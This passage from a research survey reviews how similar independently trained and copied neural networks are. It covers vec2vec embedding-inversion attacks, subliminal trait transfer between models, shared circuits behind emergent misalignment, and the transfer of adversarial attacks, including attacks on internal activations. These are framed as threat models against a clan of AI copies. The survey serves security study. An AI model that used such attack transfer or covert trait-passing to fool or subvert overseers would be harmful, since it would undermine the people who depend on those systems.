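### Translating without any shared examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, removed the need for paired data. They worked with text-embedding models, which turn each passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems store embeddings in databases. The researchers imagined an attacker who steals such a database but has neither the texts nor the model that produced the embeddings. The attacker has a different embedding model and knows only,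 for example, that the texts are in English.

Translation without examples is possible if the arrangement of the points is distinctive enough. The earlier line of five photographs starts with the cat and has positions 0, 2, 5, 11 and 13. If another network used the same spacing, we could identify the cat from the gaps alone, because only one matching preserves all the distances. If the five points were spaced evenly around a circle, ten matchings would preserve the distances, and we could not identify the cat from the gaps.

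Vec2vec, a method by Jha and colleagues, searches very large numbers of embeddings for such a match. Each model has a small network that converts its embeddings into a common format. A shared network processes the result, and another small network converts it into either model's format. The networks are trained to meet four requirements.

- The translated embeddings must look real. Other networks learn to distinguish them from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool those networks. The same contest takes place in the common format.
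- Converting an embedding into the common format and back into its own must return nearly the original.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's format and back must also return nearly the original.
- Pairs of embeddings must keep their inner products, so that texts stay as similar after translation as before.

The first requirement alone would not be enough, since a translator could produce a realistic collection while giving each text the wrong place in it. In one test, the full method matched 91% of texts correctly, but it matched almost none when either the third or the fourth requirement was removed.

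Most of the experiments used five models: GTR, Granite, GTE, E5 and Stella. The last three share an underlying language model, BERT. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on two separate sets of a million passages, taken from questions and Wikipedia answers. For each test text, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the other model's embedding of the same text than to any other candidate.

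| Test texts | Candidates | Correct matches between models with different underlying models, after translation | Correct matches between the BERT-based models, without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 59–100% |

Before translation, embeddings from models with different base models matched about as often as chance would predict. On the questions and answers, translation raised their average cosine similarity from about 0 to between 0.74 and 0.87. Jha and colleagues explain this with what they call the strong platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained with the same objective and kind of data converge so closely that someone can learn to translate between them without paired examples.

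This result is stronger than the agreement between images and captions that Huh and colleagues measured, but it covers a narrower set of networks, since the main models all have the same purpose and read the same kind of text. Koepke and colleagues also found that text models resemble each other much more than they resemble image models. Vec2vec was much less reliable when translating to and from CLIP, an image-and-text model, with correct matches ranging from almost none to 72%. These percentages would probably fall in a database of millions of texts, which would contain many more near-matches than 8,192 texts do.

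The BERT-based models are the closest equivalent here to copies of one template. Their developers probably started from BERT's trained weights, then trained the models further with their own data and methods. The embeddings still matched almost perfectly without translation on ordinary text, but less well on medical records, where matching in one direction between Stella and E5 fell to 59%. If copied minds behaved similarly, different later training would leave most of what they had in common intact, and they would differ mainly on unusual material.

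Vec2vec was also unstable. In a test, 14 of 15 training runs between related models reached 80% correct matches, but only three of 15 did so between unrelated models. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. An attacker could also make many attempts, each taking days of computing, but without the original texts would have to judge by indirect signs which attempt had worked. The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces vec2vec's more flexible networks with linear transformations.

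### What an attacker could learn

Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 Enron emails and used an existing program to reconstruct text from them. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information, including names, dates and financial details, about as many as 80% of the emails. For tweets the highest figure was 67%. The standard was lenient, since another AI model judged only whether a reconstruction revealed anything about the original. Many reconstructions were garbled.

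Medical records were harder. Jha and colleagues ranked disease descriptions by their similarity to each translated record and counted a success if at least one correct description was in the top ten. When the two embedding models were built on different underlying models, this succeeded for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when the same model had embedded both records and descriptions. Even the lower success rates could matter to patients, and they expect better translators to extract more information.

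The attack also needs many stolen embeddings. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model, a translator matched 81% of texts correctly, but with 10,000 it matched only about 1%. This could limit in practice an attacker who obtains scattered records, but it would do little to protect a clan of working copies, which might store representations of everything they read.

For such a clan, the main risk is a loss of secrecy. An attacker who captured one copy could use it as the known model and try to interpret representations stolen from copies with other training histories. If those copies had diverged only after leaving the template, the attacker might hardly need a translator. Controlling another copy would take more, because vec2vec recovers what a text was about but does not change what the other model does.

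## Which differences in training make networks differ

The argument about copied minds assumes that independently trained networks differ at least as much as copies of one template that are then trained differently. Few experiments compare the two cases directly, but researchers have studied each separately. Copies of one trained network mostly stay close to it and to each other after further training. Starting from new random weights makes networks differ more, though less than their raw weights suggest. The assumption is weakest for a network's late layers, which later training can change a great deal.

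### Copies that start from the same trained weights

Anyone who has two networks of the same design can mix them, weight by weight. If their weights are *W*₁ and *W*₂, then α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂ is also a network for every α between 0 and 1, and these mixtures form a straight line from one network to the other. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the barrier between two networks as the highest error *E* on this line minus the average error at its ends:

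barrier = max *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)].

If the two networks misclassify 8% and 10% of pictures and the worst mixture misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 21 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues treated anything below two points as no barrier, meaning that both networks lie in one connected region of low error. More recent work on combining networks, such as *Model Merging* (2026), still uses the measure, usually under the name "loss barrier".

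Frankle and colleagues made two copies of image classifiers at different points in training, then finished training both on the same pictures in different random orders. When they copied a network before any training, mixtures with weights about halfway between those of the two trained copies usually did no better than guessing. The only exception was the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits. When they made the copies later, the mixtures did about as well as the copies themselves. This happened when the copies were made after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for ResNet-50, a larger one trained on ImageNet photographs.

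Copies that split later also have less time to diverge. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained copies of two networks for the full duration after the split, and the barriers were the same as before. An operator who wanted copies in separate regions would therefore have to split them very early and repeat 80–97% of the training for each copy. The order of the data is a mild difference, however, and copies that learned different material might still end up in separate regions after a later split.

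Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned copies of it on new pictures, such as chest X-rays or quick drawings. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same new pictures, but clear barriers between networks trained on those pictures from random weights, even when both networks had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies also differed less in which pictures they got wrong.

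The researchers then used CKA to compare the representations of chest X-rays.

| Part of the network | Two fine-tuned copies | A fine-tuned copy and the original | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| First group of layers | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| Second group | 0.61 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| Third group | 0.41 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
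| Last group | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned copies were more like each other than like the original. Training on the same X-rays apparently changed both in similar ways, so giving every copy the same extra training would add little variety. The near-zero scores in the last column are puzzling, because Mehrer and colleagues found very high consistency between the first layers of separately trained networks. The contrast between the columns is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

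Language models seem to have similar regions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) made random changes to a model's weights and tested its general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. In models with seven or eight billion weights, the scores stayed the same until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. In a model with half a billion weights, the scores declined smoothly, and the stable region grew with model size. They also moved the weights of a Qwen model in the direction of a version fine-tuned by its developer. The safety score held up about as well as it did under random changes. It fell sooner when they moved the weights in the direction of a version fine-tuned on less familiar data.

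Chen and colleagues did not test mixtures along the line between two fine-tuned versions, and these could still perform badly. Their scores also count only right and wrong answers, so a model can change internally without its score changing. The probabilities behind the answers changed smoothly even where the scores stayed the same.

### Different lessons, similar internal changes

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers can use this effect to test whether copies fine-tuned on different data develop the same fault in the same way. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found similar internal directions in separately fine-tuned models and could use them to suppress the behaviour across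 models. Each direction is the average difference between a model's representations of harmful and harmless answers.

Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with three billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The copies then gave harmful answers 27–35% of the time on a wide range of other questions. To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers examined 368 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. They put the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved that model's representation in the harmful direction.

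Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. If the lists had been random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been about one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's.

| Fine-tuned on | Harmful answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
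| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Swapping in another copy's output for the three shared heads restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect that the recipient copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers.

This evidence counts against the diversification proposal, because three copies trained on different subjects developed a similar fault through many of the same parts of the network. But the final tests used only nine questions. The sample answers that defined the harmful directions all came from the copy with medical training, which may have made the copies look more alike. All three copies also learned to give bad advice through the same training method. And since harmful answers remained after the replacement, other parts of the network must contribute, which could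 differ between copies.

### Traits that pass between copies

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the method. A teacher model that favours a certain animal, such as the owl, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the animal and fine-tune a student model on the rest, and the student often comes to favour the same animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It worked when teacher and student started from the same weights and mostly failed when they didn't.

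A simplified calculation shows why shared weights would help.

1. Teacher and student both begin with weights *w*. Fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights slightly, to *w* + *d*.
2. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*.
3. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs shifts its weights in proportion to *J*ᵀ*Jd*, the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.
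4. The inner product of this shift with the teacher's own change is *d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = ‖*Jd*‖², which is never negative.

To a first approximation, a small training step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. This result doesn't follow for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Tang and colleagues tested what teacher and student have to share, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. The table gives the proportion of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. This proportion would rarely exceed 6% by chance. The figures in brackets are the median rise, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming the animal.

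| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| All their trained weights | 97% (35.3) | 86% (9.6) |
| Random start only | 47% (6.0) | 37% (2.1) |
| Training data only | 16% (1.9) | 48% (3.4) |
| Neither | 19% (0.8) | 37% (2.5) |

The Pythia models compared here all learned from the same collection of text, so for them sharing training data means seeing that text in the same order. For the OLMo models, it means learning from the same collection. Starting from the same random weights made a clear difference only in Pythia. Sharing all the trained weights, as copies of one template do at first, made a large difference in both families.

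The results for unrelated pairs in Pythia warrant some caution, because the strongest transfer often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. The researchers also found that some published Pythia models supposedly trained from different random starts actually shared one, so they trained replacements. Earlier studies that used those models may have underestimated the effect of a new start.

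Shared weights mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. The teacher passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The probabilities can reveal the trait directly, since a teacher with this preference gives words related to bears a higher probability. Excluding animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

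Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the transfer through numbers to a single direction inside the model. They calculated this direction by subtracting the model's average representation under a neutral instruction from its average under an instruction to love, say, cats. Adding it to the model's activity made the model favour cats, and removing it from the teacher almost stopped the transfer. During training, the student's representation shifted in nearly the same direction, and reversing this shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

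According to Blank and colleagues, such a direction has some effects that are meaningful in any model and others that are specific to one model. Number sequences carry the model-specific effects, which a copy can pick up but an unrelated model usually can't. For example, they found that directions taken from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting the numbers generated by a Qwen model with the same trait. The sequences may also carry a simpler signal, the frequency of each number. When Tang and colleagues preserved only how often a Pythia teacher produced each number, 40–92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5–36% in OLMo.

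Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect too fragile to matter much. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each question. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training. Without them, it did so in about 13%, not much above the original model's 8.9%.

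Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't confined to LoRA. But neither an operator nor an attacker could rely on it. Transfer may matter more over time in a clan whose copies learn from one another's work. The copies could acquire each other's traits and lose some of the variety that separate training had given them, and filtering the shared material for obvious signs of a trait wouldn't fully prevent this.

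### Starting again from random weights

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often two versions of an image classifier labelled the same picture differently. Versions saved at different points in one training run mostly agreed, but finished networks from different random starts disagreed much more.

The researchers also tried to create variety by randomly changing a trained network's weights or switching off some of its units, but the new versions stayed close to the original. At the same level of accuracy, networks trained from new random starts disagreed more, and the gap grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. If copied minds behave like this, small random changes to a template would be a poor substitute for training it again from a new random start.

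Accuracy also limits how much networks can disagree, so Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate. Suppose two networks each sort 90% of pictures correctly into ten categories. If their mistakes were independent and their wrong labels random, they would disagree on about 19% of pictures. Two networks each right 99% of the time could disagree on at most 2%. Capable copies will therefore agree on almost all ordinary inputs, however they were trained, and any useful variety has to appear on unusual ones.

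Separately trained networks look far more different in their weights. Fort and colleagues found that the weights of two networks trained from different starting points, treated as long lists of numbers, were almost at right angles, as two unrelated lists would be. Some of this difference comes only from the order of the units.

A network can compute the absolute value of a number with two units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. In network A, the first unit's weight is 1 and the second's is −1, so an input of −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order and gives the same outputs. Halfway between A and B, both weights are 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The barrier between A and B is therefore high even though they compute the same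 function, and swapping B's units back removes it.

Large networks have the same problem on a much greater scale, which is why the reordering Huh and colleagues describe could bring separately trained networks into one low-error region. A barrier between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they work differently. Bansal and colleagues' stitching experiments support this, since a simple connecting layer could join networks trained from different starting weights with little extra error.

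Reordering the units can't explain all the differences, though, because it leaves every output unchanged, and Fort and colleagues' networks gave different answers. *Convergent Learning* also reports some units without a close match in the other network. A new random start therefore seems to produce many of the same units in a new order, along with some different ones.

Two networks can share a winding region of low error and still behave differently. Fort and colleagues describe earlier work that connected separately trained networks by curved paths along which the error stayed low but the predictions changed considerably. Checking whether the error stays low along the straight line between two networks is a stricter test, because a straight line can't bend around a region of high error.

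### Different data, tasks and designs

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied what pairs of networks learned while keeping their design the same. The networks were image classifiers, image generators and small language models. In one set of experiments, the two networks in each pair had the same task and the same amount of data, but the share of examples they had in common ranged from none to all. Their representational similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap, with a few exceptions among the image generators.

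Changing the task without changing the data is harder, because new categories usually require new pictures. The researchers solved this by combining pictures of shapes and digits in various colours, so that they could label the same picture in several ways. When the tasks overlapped least, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At an intermediate overlap, each named two features, one of which they shared. At the highest, both named the shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with the overlap even though the networks in each pair were trained on identical pictures.

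This is good evidence that the task matters, but overlap may not be the only reason the networks were alike. The first pair had only eight and ten categories to distinguish, while the last had 800 each. Huh and colleagues argue that harder tasks leave fewer adequate representations, which could explain part of the increase in similarity.

Li and colleagues also calculated how closely CKA followed the amount of overlap, using mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. It was 0.36 for data, 0.57 for tasks and 0.75 when data and tasks varied together. These figures measure how predictably CKA changed, not how much, and they come from different sets of pictures, so they don't show that tasks matter more than data.

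There was also an exception when data and tasks varied together. For two collections, one with 100 categories and the other with 200, classifiers that shared more categories were less alike on ordinary test pictures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of the representations, but that can't be the whole reason, because CKA ignores a uniform change of scale. Overlap in training is probably a fairly good guide to similarity in small networks, but the study does not establish how far this applies to large ones.

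Design is harder to isolate, since networks with different designs usually differ in other ways too. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity between language models to design, but they base this on uncorrected scores. They also found that models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, and that fine-tuning to follow instructions didn't cause this, since the gap was larger without it (0.117 compared with 0.067). In Tang and colleagues' tests with number sequences, only 14% of students passed the controls when Pythia and OLMo models taught each other. A different design may therefore reduce what copies can pick up from one another, but someone copying a particular mind can't easily change its design.

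### Changes that reach the representation

Some variations change the weights but leave the representation, or at least its useful content, almost the same. Reordering units is the clearest case. The distance between two networks' weights can also be a poor guide to how similar their representations are. In Neyshabur and colleagues' study, the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a chest X-ray network were 200 apart, and those of two networks trained from random weights were not much farther apart, at 255, but the copies' representations were much more alike. For networks trained on quick drawings, the distances were 219 and 777.

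The direction of a change to a network's weights matters more than its size. Chen and colleagues found that a random change to a language model's weights could leave its scores intact, while a change of the same size in the worst possible direction destroyed all the abilities they tested. An operator would therefore learn little about how different two copies had become by measuring the distance between their weights, and would have to compare how the copies represent and answer the same inputs.

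New data and new tasks change the representation, mostly in the later layers, which bears on the assumption that independent training sets an upper limit on how much copies can vary. In the last group of layers in Neyshabur and colleagues' ResNet-50, a copy fine-tuned on X-rays had a CKA of 0.05 with the original, and two networks trained separately on X-rays had a CKA of 0.04 with each other. If one copy were retrained on X-rays and another left unchanged, their last layers might differ about as much as those of networks that never shared weights. Their earlier layers would still have much more in common, with a CKA of 0.62 in the first layer and 0.19 in the third group.

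The assumption is therefore reasonable for early and middle layers but doubtful for late ones, at least when copies go on to learn very different things. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir's three copies shared fit this pattern, since they were in the 19th and 22nd of 36 layers, but the search covered only the first 23. Later training on separate subjects could make copies quite different near the output while leaving them with the same fault in earlier layers.

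## Whether a weakness found in one network exists in another

The argument against relying on varied histories depends on the premise that networks with shared representations also share weaknesses. Researchers have tested this mostly with image classifiers, by checking whether pictures that fool one network also fool another. Such attacks carry over well between networks of the same design and less reliably between different designs. Similarity scores are poor predictors of whether an attack will carry over. Training networks to resist attacks also seems to make their remaining weaknesses more alike.

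### What counts as transfer

People still see an adversarial example as a valid input, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. In a well-known case, a network recognised a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a change people could barely see. Researchers first noticed the problem in neural networks in 2013, and simpler models, such as decision trees, have it too.

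An adversarial example transfers if it was made to fool one network, the source, and also fools another. An attacker can inspect every weight of a captured copy but may see only the behaviour of the others. Transfer makes up for this missing access by letting the attacker use the captured copy to make examples that also fool the others.

How often attacks transfer depends on whether they are targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one.

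The figures also need a baseline, because networks misclassify some unaltered pictures. If a network gets 20% of ordinary pictures wrong, an untargeted attack that succeeds 25% of the time shows very little. But with 1,000 categories, a targeted attack would succeed by luck about 0.1% of the time, so even a 5% success rate is evidence of a shared weakness.

### How often attacks carry over

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent test of whether a weakness carries over to a network trained from a new random start. The researchers trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and each labelled about 95% of pictures in CIFAR-10 correctly. They then looked for a single change that, applied to each of 20 pictures from one category, would make a network put them all in another chosen category. The change worked about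 as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to find it as on those that were. Fitting the change to seven networks instead of one made no clear difference.

This transfer rate is high for a targeted attack, which may partly reflect how much the researchers let the pictures change. Their smallest limit was 0.25 for each colour value, whereas a common limit in this field is 16/255, or about 0.06, though the two scales may differ.

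*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 network designs by how well attacks built against one worked on another. Changing the design affected the results more than changing the starting weights or training settings did. The paper concludes that a developer who wants varied networks should design a new one instead of retraining the old one.

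In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs so that a ResNet-50 would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested whether other networks made the same mistake. With the most effective method they compared, the success rate against eight other convolutional networks ranged from 15% for a revised version of ResNet-50 to 78% for a DenseNet, so related designs were not always the most exposed. The rate was only 3.9% against a vision transformer and 0.4% against CLIP. CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in its training data and objective as well as its design, so this result can't show how much different data alone would help.

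*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) reports much higher rates. It tested 14 kinds of attack on 20 convolutional networks, and the average success after transfer ranged from 46% to 94%. There are two reasons to doubt these figures. First, attacks averaged 87% success on the networks they were made for, but ten of the 14 apparently did better than that on other networks. This could happen if the transfer figures counted only pictures that had already fooled the first network, or included pictures that the second network would have misclassified anyway. Second, two of the targeted attacks transferred more often than their untargeted versions, although causing one particular wrong answer should be harder than causing any wrong answer.

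*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transfer only weakly between ordinary networks of different designs. Together, these studies suggest that changing a network's design gives a good deal of protection, especially against targeted attacks, while training the same design from a new random start gives little.

All of these experiments compare separately trained networks, so they don't directly test a template against its fine-tuned copies. At the moment of copying, every altered picture that fools the template must also fool the copy, because identical networks give identical answers. Gupta's networks never shared a trained weight but were still fooled by most of the same altered pictures, so copies with a little extra training are likely to share even more. This inference is weaker for copies that go on to learn very different things, since their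 late layers can change a great deal.

### Why one change can fool several networks

Researchers have proposed several explanations for transfer, and they lead to different expectations about copies trained on different data.

An early explanation for why networks share weaknesses is that they respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, so many tiny effects add up. Suppose a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one pixel by 0.01 alters the total by only 0.0001, but changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 1. The same changes would reduce the total by 0.5 in a second network whose weights have the same sign for 75% of the pixels, and would have no effect on the total if the signs matched for only half. Whether the weakness carries over therefore depends on how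 closely the two sets of weights match. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested something like this in 2015, but according to Klause and Bunzel, Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that it didn't hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

The linear account suggests that a fine-tuned copy is likely to keep its template's weaknesses. Suppose fine-tuning adds *d* to the template's weights *w*. A change δ in the picture then alters the copy's total by *w* · δ + *d* · δ. The first term is the template's original weakness, which the copy keeps in full. The second term cancels it only if the new training happens to counteract that particular change, and there is no reason to expect this from training on an unrelated subject. Fine-tuning may also add new weaknesses.

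In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues (2017) attribute the transfer of attacks to overlap between the directions in which two networks are vulnerable. A network can have many such directions, and an attacker needs only one that both networks share. Suppose a template has 20 independent weaknesses, and later training has a 50% chance of removing each one from a copy. Two copies would still share five on average, with only a 0.3% chance of sharing none. Copies trained on similar material would probably lose the same weaknesses and so share more of those that remain. On this account, training copies on different data would help, but they would have to diverge a long way before they had no weaknesses in common.

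*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) traces the problem to the data. A feature is a pattern in the input that a network responds to. Some features are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can create or erase them, but they still help predict the right label, so a network trained for accuracy will use them. Suppose a faint texture appears in most of the cat photographs in one collection. Any network trained on that collection may learn to rely on the texture, whatever its starting weights. Anyone who adds the texture to a picture of a dog can then fool every network that relies on it.

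This explanation makes the choice of data a more promising source of variety, because a network trained on data without the texture would not learn to rely on it. However, if the template has already learned to rely on the texture, every copy starts with the same reliance. Later training would discourage it only by making the texture useless or misleading.

The diversification argument relies on the explanation that networks share weaknesses because they share representations. If two networks place the same pictures close together, a change that moves a picture among the wrong neighbours in one network might do the same in the other. Transfer should then increase with representational similarity, and copies whose late layers have diverged should resist attacks that depend on those layers. The explanations don't exclude each other, since common fragile features would also produce overlapping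 vulnerable directions. But only the explanation based on shared representations implies that an operator could judge a clan's exposure from a similarity score.

### What similarity scores predict

Klause and Bunzel calculated CKA, a measure of representational similarity, for every pair of their 20 networks and compared it with the success of transferred attacks, using several kinds of correlation. No attack showed a consistent relationship across the networks. A few designs, such as AlexNet, showed signs of one, but the success rates of attacks made for AlexNet varied by only seven percentage points across the other networks. A new score that compared only layers at similar depths did no better.

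They also trained a decision tree, a program that makes predictions by splitting the data step by step, to estimate how well attacks would transfer from the networks' similarity and number of layers. It was accurate for two groups of attacks, but the success rates of those attacks varied so little between networks that guessing the average would also have been close. A network's size seemed to matter more than its similarity to the source network. Transferred attacks fooled the largest network 87% of the time and a very small one 68% of the time. Attacks made for small networks tended to transfer best.

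The study is weak evidence that no relationship exists. CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and most success rates were close to 90%, so there was little variation to explain. The scores also predate the correction by Gröger and colleagues. The study is better evidence that an operator can't yet estimate a clan's exposure from CKA.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues show why a high score can mislead. They tested whether two networks are insensitive to the same changes. For each picture, they started from random noise and searched for a very different image that the first network represented in almost the same way. They then ran the pictures and these substitutes through the second network and used CKA to measure how similarly it represented the two sets. A score of 1 would mean that the second network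 also represented them in the same way.

Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts had an ordinary CKA of 0.967, which is nearly perfect. They scored only 0.61 and 0.56 on the new test, depending on which network came first. They gave the substitutes the same label 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other. The two networks represented ordinary pictures similarly but differed in which changes to a picture affected them. An attacker works with changed pictures, so similarity in how networks respond to changes is more relevant, and ordinary similarity scores don't measure it.

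Networks can also share a weakness without having similar internal activity. In *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) altered pictures to fool one classifier, then showed them to three others of similar design with different starting weights. On normal pictures, the first network's representations were fairly similar to the others' at every depth. On the altered pictures, the similarity fell in deeper layers, even though the pictures fooled the other networks too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks didn't transfer by activating the same features.

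That conclusion may go too far. The attacks were untargeted, so one network might have mistaken an altered picture of a cat for a dog and another for a frog, which alone would make their deep layers differ. The attacks also fooled the original network only 41–56% of the time, so each batch probably mixed successes with failures. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the premise, in which a picture fools two networks because both represent it in the same wrong way.

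Springer and colleagues found something similar with a more demanding test. They altered one picture until the ResNet-50 represented it much like a second, unrelated picture, then measured the cosine similarity between the two pictures' representations in other networks. It was only 0.09 in an EfficientNet, where 40% of targeted attacks had succeeded, and 0.53 in CLIP, where only 0.4% had. These comparisons are rough because some networks give unrelated pictures a fairly high cosine similarity. But the EfficientNet result suggests that an attack can transfer by changing a few very sensitive features while leaving most of the representation unchanged. Fragile features and overlapping directions would explain this better than a shared overall representation.

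The premise therefore needs rewording, because networks do share exploitable weaknesses, but the evidence doesn't show that similar representations cause them. This is a problem for the diversification proposal. If a few sensitive features are enough to produce a shared weakness, an operator could change most of what a copy represents and still leave the weakness in place.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal activity

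An attacker with access to the hardware of a digital mind could alter its internal activity directly, without going through its senses. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on internal activity transfer between networks differently from attacks through the senses, and a short proof shows why.

1. The first network turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*) and calculates its output as *w* · φ(*x*).
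2. The second network has the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the output weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. Its output is (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)), which equals *w* · φ(*x*), so the two networks give the same answer to every input.
3. An attacker changes the input to *x* + δ. Both outputs become *w* · φ(*x* + δ), and the harm is identical.
4. The attacker instead adds δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ), and in general these are different.

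If *Q* is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to strengthen the second network's right answer as to weaken it. When the attacker chooses the δ that most harms the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is about √(2/(π*H*)) times the effect on the first, where *H* is the number of units in the layer. With 1,000 units, that is 2.5%, and the chance that the effect on the second network is even a fifth as large as on the first is below one in 200 million.

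Gupta and colleagues also tested the ten classifiers that differed only in their random seed by altering the internal activity at one of four layers instead of the picture. The changes fooled the network they were made for but mostly failed on the others. Changes at the first of the four layers sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had diverged less there. The researchers report a similar pattern in language models, where changes to internal activity transferred only between models whose representations already lined up closely.

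Copies of one template are the exception to this protection. They begin with the same weights, so *Q* is the identity matrix and an attack on internal activity transfers perfectly. It is less clear how quickly later training changes this, and CKA doesn't measure the change because rotation doesn't affect it. An attack on one copy's internal activity could fail on another even if their CKA is 1, and could still work if their CKA is lower. Haseeb and Tahir's experiments suggest that copies stay lined up for some time, since activity taken from one fine-tuned copy had much the same effect when they put it into another.

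An operator could restore the protection by transforming each copy's layers without changing its behaviour. The simple functions between layers in ordinary networks limit which transformations are possible, but reordering the units always works. An attacker might learn to undo the change, much as Jha and colleagues learned to translate between text embeddings.

### How hardening makes networks more alike

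A common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a developer adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data so that the network learns to ignore changes up to a certain size. Training against larger changes gives more protection but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Networks trained this way probably have fewer weaknesses, but several studies suggest that they have more of them in common.

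Springer and colleagues noticed this when they changed the network they used to create their attacks. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded when that network was an ordinary ResNet-50, one hardened against very small changes, or one hardened against changes ten times as large. The networks under attack were not hardened.

| Network under attack | Ordinary source | Slightly hardened source | More strongly hardened source |
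|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 78% | 84% | 67% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 79% | 62% |
| ResNet-50, revised version | 15% | 65% | 60% |
| MobileNet, second version | 23% | 53% | 47% |
| Vision transformer | 4% | 33% | 36% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11% | 27% |

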